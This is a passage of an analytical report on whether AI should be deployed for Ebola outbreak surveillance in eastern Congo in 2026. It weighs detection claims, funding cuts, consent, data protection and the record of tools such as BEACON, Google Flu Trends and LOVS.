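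Etien Luc Koua, who manages surveillance work for WHO's African office, says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that epidemic intelligence has cut the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. This is WHO's figure for its own work, and it is hard to reconcile with an Ebola outbreak that went unnoticed for weeks. If two days is an average, a few outbreaks may still have been detected very late, and those are the most likely to become large epidemics.

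AI is only part of the strategy. Gulf News' *WHO Pandemic Hub sets ambitious goal to detect new outbreaks* lists five programmes: EIOS, a pathogen sequencing network, a pool of more than 2,000 modelling and data experts, support for national surveillance in more than 83 countries, and a new programme on secure data systems and the responsible adoption of AI. A country could make real progress towards the goal by hiring laboratory technicians. Still, a one-day deadline favours automation, because no human team can read hundreds of thousands of articles in that time.

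Governments have also added more general pressure. At a UN meeting on pandemics on 25 September they called for sustained investment in preparedness, and in October a large majority of the General Assembly adopted a political declaration. A group of campaigners welcomed the declaration and told governments to keep their word, in a statement published in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). At the September meeting, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, linked COVID-19 to more than 20 million excess deaths and over $10 trillion in economic losses, according to Gulf News' *World leaders renew commitment to pandemic preparedness*. Those figures cover the whole pandemic, and nobody knows how much of these losses faster detection would have prevented.

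### What funders and AI companies have offered

The WHO Foundation has made the most direct public appeals. *Prepare, Predict, Act*, which ends with a request for donations, calls speed "the baseline" and credits AI-enabled surveillance, flexible money and regional supply hubs with helping to make a fast response possible. The foundation's June article on PDX said "Delays cost lives" and gave Uganda as the example. It reported that on 15 May PDX put the probability of Ebola spilling over from Congo into Uganda at 80%. But the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of Uganda's outbreak that same day, so the forecast can have given Uganda a few hours' warning at most.

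The Gates Foundation has signed two large agreements with AI developers, and neither is mainly about outbreaks. The first, which the news site Observer reported in January 2026, is a $50 million project with OpenAI called Horizon1000. It starts in Rwanda and is meant to reach 1,000 primary care clinics within two years. Its language models help register patients, decide who needs care first and arrange referrals. As a by-product, a clinic using them might notice an unusual cluster of fevers sooner.

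The second agreement, signed with Anthropic in May, comes closer to surveillance. It is worth $200 million over four years, though much of that isn't cash. The foundation contributes grants, programme design and expertise, while Anthropic provides usage credits for Claude and help from its technical staff (Quartz, 2026). According to AI Spectrum India, the partners also want to help governments strengthen their "health intelligence systems". The forecasting work named in PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Gates Foundation Form $200 Million Health-Focused Pact* is on malaria and tuberculosis, which are present all year round.

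Claude has also been used in the Ebola response. Antena 3's *Cum ajută Inteligența Artificială în lupta cu bolile grave*, a Romanian account of a Euronews story, reports that it helped analyse digitised notes from community health workers. WHO's African office, CEPI and Congo's national biomedical research institute took part.

The documented pressure on developers consists of targets, appeals, gifts and partnerships. As of early November 2026, there appears to be no public record of the UN, WHO or any government formally asking an AI laboratory to release a restricted system (a model the laboratory keeps from general sale because of what it can do) for outbreak tracking. The US defence department did press Anthropic to lift restrictions on Claude, but for military work.

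Most of the case for deploying during an emergency supports using models that anyone can already buy. Somebody who wanted a restricted model released would also have to show that it could do something for a district team that the available models can't. A restricted model's exceptional skill at hacking or chemistry wouldn't help much with a hotline message in Swahili.

### Fewer people to do the work

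Supporters also argue that AI should be compared with the surveillance teams that remain after aid cuts, which have removed much of the staff. *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026), an analysis by the US health policy organisation KFF, reports that the US aid agency USAID had employed dozens of people with expertise in outbreak surveillance and response. The Trump administration dissolved the agency in 2025 and dismissed almost all its staff. A freeze on foreign aid that year also led partner organisations to lay off workers and stop disease detection work in Congo and Uganda, including work on Ebola, though some programmes later resumed under waivers. New US agreements with the two countries promise 27% less health funding over the next five years than they received over the last five.

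The United States has also left WHO, where it had been one of the largest donors to the Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which WHO can spend before an appeal raises any money. By late May 2026, donors had put only $5.4 million into the fund that year, and KFF judged it nearly exhausted. WHO had just taken out $3.9 million for Ebola, less than 1% of the more than $500 million that the WHO Foundation expected the response to cost. Think Global Health reported a complaint from Africa CDC that other early pledges had shrunk from $500 million to $290 million within a week.

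Washington has only partly withdrawn. It announced $23 million for the two governments within two days of learning of the outbreak, more than it gave in the first weeks of a 2018 outbreak in Congo. But emergency money can't quickly bring back experienced epidemiologists who lost their jobs a year earlier.

At the launch of Horizon1000, Bill Gates said that AI would help "do more with less", which is the conclusion supporters want. How well this works depends on which jobs are unfilled. If a ministry has lost the people who read reports and compile tables, software can take over a good part of their work. But Nizi, one of the worst-affected health zones, is short of people to walk from house to house. Bagalwa and Banchereau followed a surveillance worker there who starts at eight in the morning and gets home around eleven at night, sometimes midnight. A colleague buys her own disinfectant.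 Staff at the local treatment centre went on strike in August after more than three months without pay. AI credits can't pay those salaries, but donors may be tempted to fund the software because it costs less.

### What a delay costs

The calculation behind "delays cost lives" is short. Suppose cases double every ten days, a figure whose source the section on detection examines. If an outbreak has $N_0$ cases today and nobody intervenes, then after $t$ days it has

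$$N(t) = N_0 \times 2^{t/10}$$

If cases double every ten days, 100 cases today become 400 in twenty days. Responders who start twenty days late therefore have four times as many patients, each with contacts to trace.

The same formula can be applied to smaller delays. Koua claims a cut in detection time from seven days to two, which would mean the response begins with about 29% fewer cases. Saving one day would mean about 7% fewer. Euronews' *AI in healthcare* (2026) describes producing a situation report in an hour instead of a day. That would reduce cases at the start of the response by roughly 7% at most, and only if the whole response had been waiting for the report.

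The formula assumes, among other things, that the growth rate stays constant, and the case counts show how quickly that assumption fails. WHO had 246 suspected cases on 17 May and almost 746 four days later. An outbreak that doubles every ten days doesn't grow that fast, so officials must mostly have been finding patients who were already ill. From then to mid-August the total rose about sixfold, or roughly one doubling a month, though the counts don't all use the same definition of a case. Had cases doubled every ten days all summer, the total would have passed 250,000. The formula is a fair guide to the first weeks, when early warning brings most of its benefit, but it is a bad guide by an outbreak's sixth month.

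It also leaves out false alarms. If the software sends a team to the wrong district for three days, those days count against the software at the same rate.

The biggest assumption is that an earlier warning leads to earlier action, which often wouldn't happen in Nizi. Teams there receive 60 to 70 alerts a day, and across the outbreak 60% to 70% of new cases are people whom nobody was monitoring as contacts. If a team received 65 alerts a day and could investigate 50, after ten days it would have 150 alerts waiting, or three full days of work. A system that found a new signal five days sooner would add it to the queue five days sooner, but the patient might see a health worker no earlier.

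A supporter can reply that the queue is a reason to use AI. Software that merges duplicate alerts or moves the most dangerous ones to the top would help even if it never discovered anything, and an officer who no longer spends a day on the situation report can spend it on investigations. This seems right, but it supports using modest office software, which is quite different from an AI that spots the next pandemic.

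Timing raises a similar difficulty. CEPI (2026) wrote in its review of the response that speed "depends on what is already in place on Day 1". A tool introduced in the sixth month is too late for that. Supporters would answer that every newly infected district has its own Day 1, and that staff who learn the system now will have it ready for the next outbreak.

### Borrowing the rules for unproven Ebola drugs

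Medicine has faced a similar problem. In the summer of 2014, two American aid workers with Ebola received ZMapp, an antibody drug that nobody had tested in people. WHO convened a panel of ethicists and scientists, who agreed in August that doctors could ethically offer unproven treatments in that epidemic, on conditions that included informed consent and freedom of choice. The panel also said that doctors had a moral duty to collect and share what they learned.

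WHO turned this into general rules, called "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions", in its *Guidance for Managing Ethical Issues in Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2016). WHO wrote the rules for treatments and doesn't appear to have extended them to surveillance software. The table lists the seven conditions and what each might mean for the cholera hotline.

| Condition for an unproven treatment | Possible equivalent for the hotline |
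|---|---|
| No proven effective treatment exists | No tested tool or available staff could read the messages in time |
| Researchers can't start a clinical trial immediately | The ministry can't run a proper comparison before it needs the system |
| Early data, at least from laboratory or animal studies, support the treatment, and a qualified scientific committee finds the likely benefit worth the risk | The system has performed well on old messages in the local languages, and independent experts have judged the results |
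| The country's authorities and an ethics committee approve | The same |
| There are enough resources to keep the risks low | Staff check every draft, and a named person can switch the system off |
| The patient gives informed consent | No obvious equivalent |
| Doctors monitor the use and share the results promptly | The ministry records missed outbreaks and false alarms, and publishes them |

The comparison appeals to supporters because the two situations share a deadly outbreak, a lack of proven options and no time for the usual tests. The rules also avoid both forbidding everything untested and letting anyone try anything. They would make approval stricter in one respect, because the third condition calls for evidence about the product, while WHO's vetting of donated tools concentrates on the donor and sets no standard of accuracy.

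But anyone who borrows the rules has to adopt all of them. The first condition is hard to meet, because a simpler tool or ten more clerks might do the job. The last is easy to promise and then forget within a few months.

The later history of ZMapp shows why WHO also wanted emergency use to give way to proper trials. In 2018 doctors in Congo gave patients several experimental Ebola treatments under these rules, including ZMapp. A randomised trial that began that November compared four of them. About half the patients on ZMapp died, compared with roughly a third of those on either of two newer antibody treatments. Without the trial, doctors could have kept using ZMapp, unaware that other treatments worked better. WHO hasn't softened its position since. In May 2026 its chief scientist, Sylvie Briand, said that any use of treatments against Bundibugyo would need strict protocols and meaningful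 data collection (Donmez, 2026, *WHO chief says Ebola situation in DR Congo 'deeply worrisome'*).

A comparable trial of software would be fairly simple. The ministry could first give the hotline system to half its districts, chosen by lot, and see whether they investigated real outbreaks sooner than the rest.

### Can a population consent?

The empty space in the table marks the main objection to the analogy. A patient who takes an experimental drug knows about it, can refuse it and bears most of the risk. A displaced family whose neighbour rings the hotline may never find out that software read the message. This is a serious problem because WHO's 2016 guidance justifies emergency use partly by the patient's right to weigh the risks. Someone with Ebola may also have little to lose by trying a drug, whereas most people under surveillance are healthy and can lose a good deal if a false alarm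 closes their market or gives their community a reputation for disease.

Supporters can answer that disease surveillance has never depended on individual consent. Doctors report cholera cases whether or not the patient agrees, because a count that misses many cases is of little use and an epidemic also harms people who had no say. WHO's *Guidelines on Ethical Issues in Public Health Surveillance* (2017) states that people have an obligation to contribute, and that informed consent isn't ethically required, when the authorities need reliable and complete data and have the relevant protections in place. Permission has to come from public sources instead, such as a law, an ethics committee and talks with the community.

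That reply works well when a ministry uses a new method to read reports it already collects, but less well when the software uses the data in a new way, for instance when messages about named patients go to a company abroad or when the system starts contacting people by itself. And when a system is untested, people disagree about whether the protections are good enough in the first place.

A ministry could narrow the gap without asking every resident to sign a form. It could explain the system to community leaders before switching it on, let callers ask for a person, and tell people how to challenge a wrong report. The hotline also depends on people's willingness to call. In May somebody set fire to tents and medical supplies at a hospital in Ituri, and Tedros warned of growing distrust of outside authorities. If callers came to believe that a foreign company was listening in, they might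 stop calling, and the ministry would then detect less than it did before it had the software.

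## The case for waiting, or for using simpler tools

Some opponents of bringing new AI into an outbreak response would wait until somebody has tested the software and written rules for it. Others would rather put the money and attention into laboratories, protective equipment and wages, and care little whether the software ever arrives. In late 2025, WHO's European office ran a forum on health AI with members from 105 countries. Infobae's *Un foro de la OMS pide que el avance de la IA* (2026) reports that the members, who spoke for themselves and not for WHO, concluded that countries should judge their progress by how ready they are to govern the technology rather than how fast they deploy it, and that a health system must sometimes delay or reject a tool.

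### When the response is the bottleneck

More warnings don't help if nobody is free to act on them, and eastern Congo was close to that point in August 2026. Nizi's surveillance teams were struggling to keep up with the alerts they already had, and a strike there temporarily closed the treatment centre. Many other front-line workers in Ituri province had stopped work over pay. One Bunia resident blamed their strike for the deaths of his two brothers, according to AP's *WHO Chief Says Ebola Outbreak is Outpacing Response* (2026).

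Someone looking for a simpler tool for Nizi might well start with the payroll. The government said pay was late because it was checking the payroll after finding unrelated names on the lists, and was also switching from cash to mobile money, according to AP's *Exhausted health workers in Congo struggle to keep up* (2026). Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, said the money was there. Sierra Leone had a similar problem in 2014, and paying its Ebola workers by mobile phone cut the average wait from over a month to about a week, according to the Better Than Cash Alliance, which promotes digital payments.

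Health workers became much better at visiting known contacts but still failed to identify many others. *Ebola outruns containment in eastern Congo as contact tracing falters* (The Spokesman-Review) reports that they saw only 342 of 1,603 known contacts, or about 21%, on 21 May. By 12 August they were seeing 17,460 of 20,740, or 84% (WHO, 2026). Yet 60% to 70% of new patients still weren't on a contact list. To list a contact, somebody has to ask a patient whom they have eaten with, nursed or helped to bury, and the patient has to be willing to answer, so software can't do much when a patient dies at home before anyone asks.

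This hadn't improved by the autumn. In late October officials said that only 12% of confirmed cases had come from known contacts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Ebola cases top 10,000 in DR Congo as contact tracing falters*, though that figure may cover the whole outbreak and not just recent cases. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) states that 335 of the 512 deaths reported in the two weeks to 3 November happened outside treatment centres. After an attack in November killed 66 civilians, responders lost touch with more than 1,000 contacts they had already identified, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola kills 70% of infected under-five children, WHO raises alarm*. In Geneva Health Files' *Emergency Humanitarian Response ≠ Public Health Epidemic control* (2026), the physician Sivakumaran Murgasampillay argues that security and rural access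 should be the central variable in understanding the epidemic, and complains that the response treats them as outside constraints.

Ordinary measures have worked quickly elsewhere in Congo. During an Ebola outbreak in Kasai province in September 2025, responders raised the share of contacts they were following from 19% to over 90% in two weeks. They also began testing samples on site, which brought results in four to six hours instead of four to five days. allAfrica's *Accelerating Response to End Ebola Outbreak* (2025) describes these measures without mentioning AI. On-site testing alone saved close to the five days that WHO's African office claims epidemic intelligence saves. But the Kasai outbreak was much easier to handle, with 48 confirmed and probable cases in a single health zone and a licensed vaccine.

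The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that early warning is very valuable to a team that can act on it. Uganda, which had cases of the same virus, declared its outbreak over on 28 July after 20 confirmed cases and two deaths. All the listed contacts completed their follow-up, according to the broadcaster Channel Africa. In Congo, the virus had reached 67 health zones in eight provinces by mid-November, and somebody could have found the first case in each zone sooner. *Six Months On, Accessing Hard-to-Reach Communities Key to Halting Ebola Outbreak* (allAfrica, 2026) reports that responders had by then halted rapid transmission in several places, including Nizi itself. The overload in Nizi in August is a good reason to find out how many alerts a district can investigate before buying anything that produces more of them, but it hardly justifies leaving a quiet district without a better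 alarm.

### Consent and the willingness to report

People still cite a dispute about surveillance from the earlier Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Aid organisations and researchers wanted mobile phone companies to hand over call detail records, which list who rang whom, when, and through which mast, and so show roughly where each phone has been. Researchers hoped to map how people moved between regions and predict where the virus would spread next. Some people also hoped to trace individual contacts.

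Sean McDonald, who ran a company making text-messaging software for aid work, objected to using phone records against Ebola in *Ebola: A Big Data Disaster* (2016). Phone users hadn't agreed to this use, and the law was unclear. In Liberia, his main example, releasing identifiable records might have been illegal. He also doubted that the records would help. Researchers had developed their movement models largely for malaria, which mosquitoes carry, whereas Ebola passes through direct contact with body fluids. A phone mast can serve thousands of people, and its records can't show which of them touched each other. McDonald saw an opportunity in such data, but he thought that using it this way amounted to an experiment on people in a disaster, without the protections that participants normally get.

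Part of his objection has a technical answer. A phone company can count journeys between districts on its own computers and release only the totals, which are enough to map population movement (the next section covers a 2026 study of phone mobility). But totals can't be used to trace contacts, which requires knowing who the people are.

Someone who needs food, or whose child has a fever, can't easily refuse an aid agency's terms, which makes their consent less meaningful. Mark Latonero's *Stop Surveillance Humanitarianism* (2019) discusses Yemen, where the World Food Programme wanted to register recipients biometrically to stop the theft of food, and the Houthi authorities resisted. It warns that large data systems built by aid agencies can leave desperate people more exposed. Mirca Madianou's *Technocolonialism* (2019) argues that digital projects for refugees renew colonial patterns of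 dependency, since agencies and companies gain data and a place to experiment while refugees bear the risk.

Neither of them was writing mainly about outbreaks, and an unfair bargain doesn't by itself reduce reporting. The practical worry is that it will. WHO and Africa CDC said in August that people must be able to "report alerts early and seek care without fear", and that communities must take a direct part in surveillance, according to HIFA's *Africa CDC and WHO call for urgent action to contain Ebola* (2026). Suppose that each outbreak leads to one call to the cholera hotline, that officers recognise 60% of them for what they are, and that AI raises this to 75%. If a fifth of callers then stop ringing, the ministry is back where it started:

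$$0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.60$$

The result would be worse if the callers with the most frightening news were the first to give up.

Nobody seems to know whether AI would put off that many people. Six patients, three with confirmed Ebola, fled when treatment tents burned in Ituri in May, but the dispute behind the fire was over a body that health workers wouldn't release for burial, not over data. A joint WHO and EU report on health AI in Europe warned that systems introduced without public input "may face resistance or rejection", according to WAM's *74% of EU countries use AI tools in health services* (2026), but this is a prediction rather than a measurement.

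There is also a good argument that waiting damages trust, because people stop ringing a hotline if nobody comes. Software that gets a team to a village a day sooner may do more for the hotline's reputation than any privacy notice, as long as the ministry has been honest about using it.

### Data that outlives the emergency

In March 2020 Singapore launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to record which phones had been near each other. Ministers assured the public that the government would use the data only for contact tracing, and by the end of the year more than 70% of residents had joined. On 4 January 2021 a minister, Desmond Tan, told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations.

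Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed police to demand data when Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, gave his assurance. He later admitted that he hadn't thought of the Code, and police had already used the power in a murder case. He made the promise in good faith, but it had no legal force against the older statute.

The hotline's messages would be at least as sensitive. They could show who is ill, who has just arrived and which village they came from. In a district at war, both the army and the militias might want that information, and a health minister's promise wouldn't stop either from seeking it.

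In Singapore's defence, parliament limited police access to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism in February 2021, and in 2023 the government said it had deleted the identifiable data, apart from records linked to one murder case. Other countries used apps built on a system from Apple and Google that kept the record of encounters on each person's phone, so there was no central database of contacts for police to demand. The hotline couldn't fully copy this design, because an officer has to read the message, but the ministry could remove names once the officer has finished investigating. These examples are good reasons to write the limits into law before collecting any data, but they are less reassuring where an armed group could take the computer from the district office.

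### The price of raising the alarm

An outbreak warning can seriously harm a country even when it is correct. In November 2021 South African scientists reported the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. WHO's Director-General raised the same concern over Ebola in November 2026, warning that blanket travel restrictions could discourage transparent reporting. WHO's updated recommendations that month aim to stop the virus at its source without interfering unnecessarily with flights, according to Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026). But WHO can't enforce its recommendations. Under Article 43 of the International Health Regulations,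 a state that goes further must give its reasons, and WHO can ask it to reconsider.

A simple calculation shows why earlier detection could make a government less open. Let $p$ be the probability that a signal is a real outbreak, $H$ the value of early foreign help if it is, and $R$ the cost of the restrictions that follow an announcement, whether or not the alarm proves right. A government that thought only about these would announce when

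$$pH > R$$

If help is worth \$50 million and restrictions cost \$20 million, the ministry reports a suspected outbreak only when it is more than 40% sure the outbreak is real. AI is supposed to find outbreaks while the evidence is still weak and $p$ is low, so the ministry might have a valuable early signal and a financial reason not to report it.

The calculation leaves out the cost of being caught. Say the government keeps quiet about a real outbreak, outsiders find out with probability $q$, and the damage to its trade and reputation is then $C$. It should now announce when

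$$p(H + qC) > R$$

With $C$ at \$60 million and an even chance of discovery, the threshold falls from 40% to 25%. This is the strongest answer to the argument about secrecy, because software that scans public sources raises $q$. A ministry gains little by hiding an outbreak that WHO has already picked up from local radio, though it could respond by silencing the source. In January 2020, for example, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness.

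The treaty also lets a government ask WHO for help with an uncertain signal before airlines or the public hear about it. Article 11 generally stops WHO from passing a state's notification on to other countries until the event meets certain conditions, such as confirmed international spread. Article 11 doesn't bind an AI developer that hosts the hotline, or a donor with access to its dashboard, so the contract would have to require the same confidentiality from them.

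### What WHO asks of AI health research

WHO took up several of these concerns in its September 2026 report on research ethics, *Artificial intelligence-related health research*. Privacy International, a campaign group, had said of WHO's earlier guidance that more remained to be done to challenge the assumption that AI would bring benefits (*Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*). WHO still expects great things of AI, but the new report is mostly about gaps in oversight. Many studies escape ethics review because they use anonymous or public data. Committees often see a project too early to know its risks, and many lack members who understand AI. The consent people gave when their data was first collected may not fit what an AI system does with it later.

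WHO offers "considerations" and not binding rules. The main ones are:

- Researchers should look for risks and test for errors before they begin, and disclose what they find.
- Ethics committees need more money and training, and a country with little AI research could set up one specialised committee or share one with its neighbours.
- Where a study is exempt from ethics review, another body, such as a committee that controls access to the data, could examine it.
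- Funders should write enforceable ethical conditions into their grants.
- Governments should make rules for health data that leaves the country.

WHO warns against "health data colonialism", in which outsiders, mostly from rich countries, take data from poorer ones without proper regard for consent, privacy or the community's interests. WHO's research ethics committee has sometimes given local teams the first use of data collected in their country, though WHO concedes that this delays other research.

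All this applies to research, and a ministry could say that its hotline is routine surveillance. This distinction has the awkward effect of subjecting the more careful plan to more scrutiny. A ministry that tested the software in half its districts, as suggested earlier, would be doing research and ought to go to a committee, while one that switched it on everywhere and measured nothing could probably skip the review.

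New Zealand avoids this problem by having a national group review both requests to use public health data for AI and proposals to put AI tools into service, whatever the project is called. One proposed algorithm would predict which patients would die within six months, a prognosis that affects who may choose an assisted death there. The algorithm looked feasible and possibly accurate, but the group raised concerns about who would see the prediction and how it might sway doctors.

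### A narrow tool with an end date

Someone who accepts much of this case could still let the ministry have its hotline software, under strict limits. The software would read incoming messages, merge duplicates, put the most worrying first and draft alerts for the district officer. It would not be allowed to send anything or use phone locations.

The ministry would hold the data and decide on every change. Ideally it would run an open-weight model on its own computers, so that the messages stayed in the country and the developer could not withdraw the model. Ministries without the engineers to do this could share a regional service, but each would have to trust the host.

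National control of the data also does not protect people from their own government. TraceTogether was a government app on government servers. The terms would need a law that keeps police and soldiers away from the data, and a body outside the ministry with the power to check that they comply.

The approval would end on a fixed date, perhaps after six months. An approval tied to the end of the emergency could last much longer. WHO declared polio an international emergency in 2014, and that emergency was still in force more than ten years later. Officials can extend fixed dates too, so a renewal should require a new decision based on published figures for missed outbreaks and false alarms. Supporters of faster deployment would find six months short, since staff might only just have learned the system. But if the tool has helped, there should be some evidence of it by then.

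The last term, deleting the data, is difficult because deletion protects callers from the police and from anyone who steals the computer, but can also destroy the evidence of a mistake. If the software buried a message and a village waited two weeks for help, the families would need that message and a record of what the software did with it to find out what went wrong or to claim compensation. The ministry could delete most messages soon after each investigation, but lodge an encrypted copy of the disputed ones and the software's log with a court or an ombudsman until the time limit for claims runs out.

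## Does AI find and track outbreaks better?

Whether to deploy AI now or wait depends partly on whether it would find an outbreak sooner, or track it more accurately, than a country's existing staff and databases. The Ebola epidemic in Congo is an unusually good test because WHO had its surveillance platforms running before the outbreak began, and several groups then used AI or statistical models to track it.

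### Six weeks without a diagnosis

Nobody has identified the first patient. The earliest case known to WHO was a health worker who fell ill on 24 April 2026 with fever, vomiting and bleeding, and died in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province. That person had probably caught the virus from someone else. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that the US CDC dated the first case to around 1 April, and that three Red Cross workers who later died had probably caught the virus in late March.

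By then patients were also dying at the hospital in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining area of Ituri. A field report relayed by RSOE EDIS, a disaster-monitoring service, counted 55 deaths there between 1 April and 13 May. Mortality on the internal medicine ward rose from 9% in April to 31% in May.

On 5 May WHO's country office noticed social media reports of an unusual cluster of deaths around Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with its standard Ebola cartridge, and all were negative. The cartridge doesn't detect the Bundibugyo virus, as Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann (2026) explain in *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. The samples then went to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, which found an Ebola-type virus in eight of them and had identified the species by 15 May. WHO announced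 the PHEIC on 17 May, although its outbreak notice dates the decision to 16 May.

WHO described a "critical four-week detection gap", but the two dates it gives, 25 April and 14 May, are less than three weeks apart. If the first case was around 1 April, the gap was more than six weeks.

AI could have helped with only part of that delay. Nobody at WHO knew of a problem until 5 May, and better surveillance might have changed that. For the next ten days, the authorities knew about the deaths but didn't have the right test to hand. A suitable test in Bunia might have confirmed the outbreak about a week sooner, but software that reads reports would not have.

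The outbreak then grew into the second largest Ebola epidemic on record. The table gives Congo's confirmed cases. A WHO official presented the July figures at a meeting summarised by ANRS (2026), the French agency for research on infectious diseases. The August figures come from WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), a notice that WHO reissues as the numbers change. The later figures are WHO counts reported by two news outlets, The Rio Times in *Congo Ebola Outbreak Passes 11,500 Cases* (2026) for September and Infokava in *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) for late November.

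| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 321 | 48 | Think Global Health |
| 17 June | 896 | 234 | Bhadelia and colleagues |
| 16 July | 2,124 | 823 | ANRS |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | WHO |
| 23 September | 7,890 | 3,799 | The Rio Times |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 5,678 | WHO |
| 29 November | 12,366 | 6,082 | Infokava |

The total nearly tripled in the first half of June, partly because laboratories were catching up, but took twelve weeks to double between late August and mid-November. Even the later figures may be too low. The Straits Times' *Congo’s Ebola cases exceed 12,000 as responders struggle to contain outbreak* mentions a Reuters analysis of satellite images that suggested officials had missed many deaths in two of the worst-hit areas. The official count is therefore a rather unreliable standard for scoring forecasts.

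### Did any system notice first?

There appears to be no public record of EIOS or PDX raising a signal about Ituri before 5 May. EIOS scans social media, so it may have helped WHO's country office find the reports that day, but WHO hasn't said so. On the day Uganda's outbreak became known, PDX put a high probability on Ebola spreading there. CARNET's *2026 Ebola epidemic*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, mentions a possible earlier signal on 30 April but doesn't attribute it to AI.

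The best-documented candidate is BEACON, a surveillance programme at Boston University that uses AI to help find informal reports of disease. Bhadelia and her co-authors, who work on it, went back through its reports from March and April for illnesses resembling Ebola in Congo and nearby countries. They found four:

- On 9 March, a suspected Ebola case in Beni, in the Congolese province of North Kivu. The ministry acknowledged it the same evening but never published the laboratory results.
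- On 10 March, a death in Kasai province after a patient vomited blood. Others in the village reportedly had similar symptoms. An Ebola test was negative, according to unofficial reports.
- On 30 March, a cluster in Burundi near the Congolese border that eventually reached 35 people, five of whom died. Tests for more than 200 pathogens were negative.
- On 22 April, three suspected cases in South Sudan. The first tests there were negative too.

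None of the four clusters was in Ituri, and Bhadelia and colleagues do not claim that any belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak. They also chose these reports after they knew about the outbreak. Without a count of similar clusters in an ordinary spring, nobody can tell whether four is unusually many, and they note that clusters in the region often go undiagnosed.

In all four episodes, investigators or a laboratory looked into the illness, early tests were negative or their results went unpublished, and no cause ever became public. Much the same happened in Bunia, except that the deaths continued and somebody sent the samples on for further testing. Faster detection would have added a fifth unexplained episode to four that nobody was following up. A ministry might gain more from a rule that keeps the investigation of a cluster of deaths open until a laboratory finds the cause, and it could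 track those investigations in a spreadsheet.

The hospital's own figures should have raised the alarm, since a death rate that more than triples on one ward ought to cross any threshold, and checking it takes only arithmetic. But the jump came in May, so a threshold would probably have gained days rather than weeks. WHO thought that health workers hadn't suspected Ebola because other fevers were circulating, and software can't detect unusual signs in records if nobody wrote them down.

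### Two earlier claims to have been first

The first international alerts of COVID-19 are another example. Late on 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan and rated its seriousness three out of five. Marjorie Pollack, an epidemiologist at ProMED, a mailing list where experts share outbreak news, was already asking her contacts about the same rumours. ProMED published a fuller account about half an hour after HealthMap's alert. The next day, WHO's office in China found a statement on the Wuhan health commission's website, and EIOS picked up ProMED's post.

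The software was very slightly faster, but the human message was easier to act on. Both depended on doctors in Wuhan who had noticed something unusual and on people who leaked or posted the news. EIOS was processing information that a person had already judged important.

Google Flu Trends shows a risk of using search data to track an epidemic. From 2008, Google counted certain searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu symptoms, a week or two ahead of the official figures. Its engineers had chosen the search terms by comparing about 50 million candidates with past flu data. With so many candidates, some will match by coincidence, such as searches for winter sports, which rise and fall with flu because both are seasonal.

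Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the swine flu pandemic in spring 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that it later overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks from August 2011. Simply projecting the official figures forward from a couple of weeks earlier gave better estimates. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

Lazer and his colleagues also found that combining the search data with the old official figures worked better than using either alone. The fairest lesson from Flu Trends for today's tools is that a new source of data may well add useful information, but its developers first have to show that it beats the conventional method.

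### A forecast that was likely to come true

One AI-assisted tool, the Latent Outbreak Visibility System (LOVS), produced a forecast before the outbreak was confirmed. LOVS gathers public reports about the epidemic, estimates where it may spread and answers questions in ordinary language. One person built and maintains it, with help from AI coding agents. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, an early version forecast on 20 April that laboratories would confirm at least one new filovirus spillover in sub-Saharan Africa within six months. Filoviruses include Ebola and Marburg, and a spillover is a jump from animals to people. Congo confirmed the outbreak 24 days after the forecast.

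How surprising was that? By a rough count, 11 filovirus outbreaks in the region between 2021 and 2025 seem to have started with a new spillover: in Guinea in 2021; Congo, Ghana and Uganda in 2022; Equatorial Guinea and Tanzania in 2023; Rwanda in 2024; and Tanzania, Uganda, Congo and Ethiopia in 2025. That is 11 in ten half-years, or 1.1 per half-year. If outbreaks occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one in any six months is

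$$1 - e^{-1.1} \approx 0.67$$

Counting half-years gives almost the same answer, since seven of those ten had at least one. Someone who made this forecast every six months, without any data on weather or deforestation, would have been right about two-thirds of the time.

The virus was also probably already spreading in Ituri on 20 April, so the forecast in effect predicted when a laboratory would detect it. The forecast covered the whole of sub-Saharan Africa, which gave a clinic in Mongbwalu no particular reason to take an extra blood sample. A forecast that named Ituri, or even eastern Congo, would have been much more impressive.

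LOVS has since published forecasts with fixed dates, which is good practice and makes it easier to judge than most of its rivals. On 22 June it forecast that by 19 July confirmed cases would exceed 1,965 and deaths would exceed 988. The official totals were 2,423 and 967, so it was right about cases and narrowly wrong about deaths. The threshold for cases was fairly low. From 896 on 17 June, cases needed to double only every 28 days to exceed it, and they had recently been doubling about every 11. A forecast that gives only a minimum also can't show whether a model is good or just cautious, because 50,000 cases would have counted as a success.

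Apolitical reports that the developer of LOVS sent UNICEF a set of recommendations in June, and that UNICEF's updated plan at the end of July had most of the same priorities. The tool may have been six weeks ahead, but it is equally possible that LOVS and UNICEF's planners drew on the same public reports, or that UNICEF's priorities hadn't changed much since June. No outside evaluation of LOVS appears to have been published. Its more solid achievement is probably gathering more than 7,000 cited facts from scattered organisations into one searchable place.

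### Where the virus would travel

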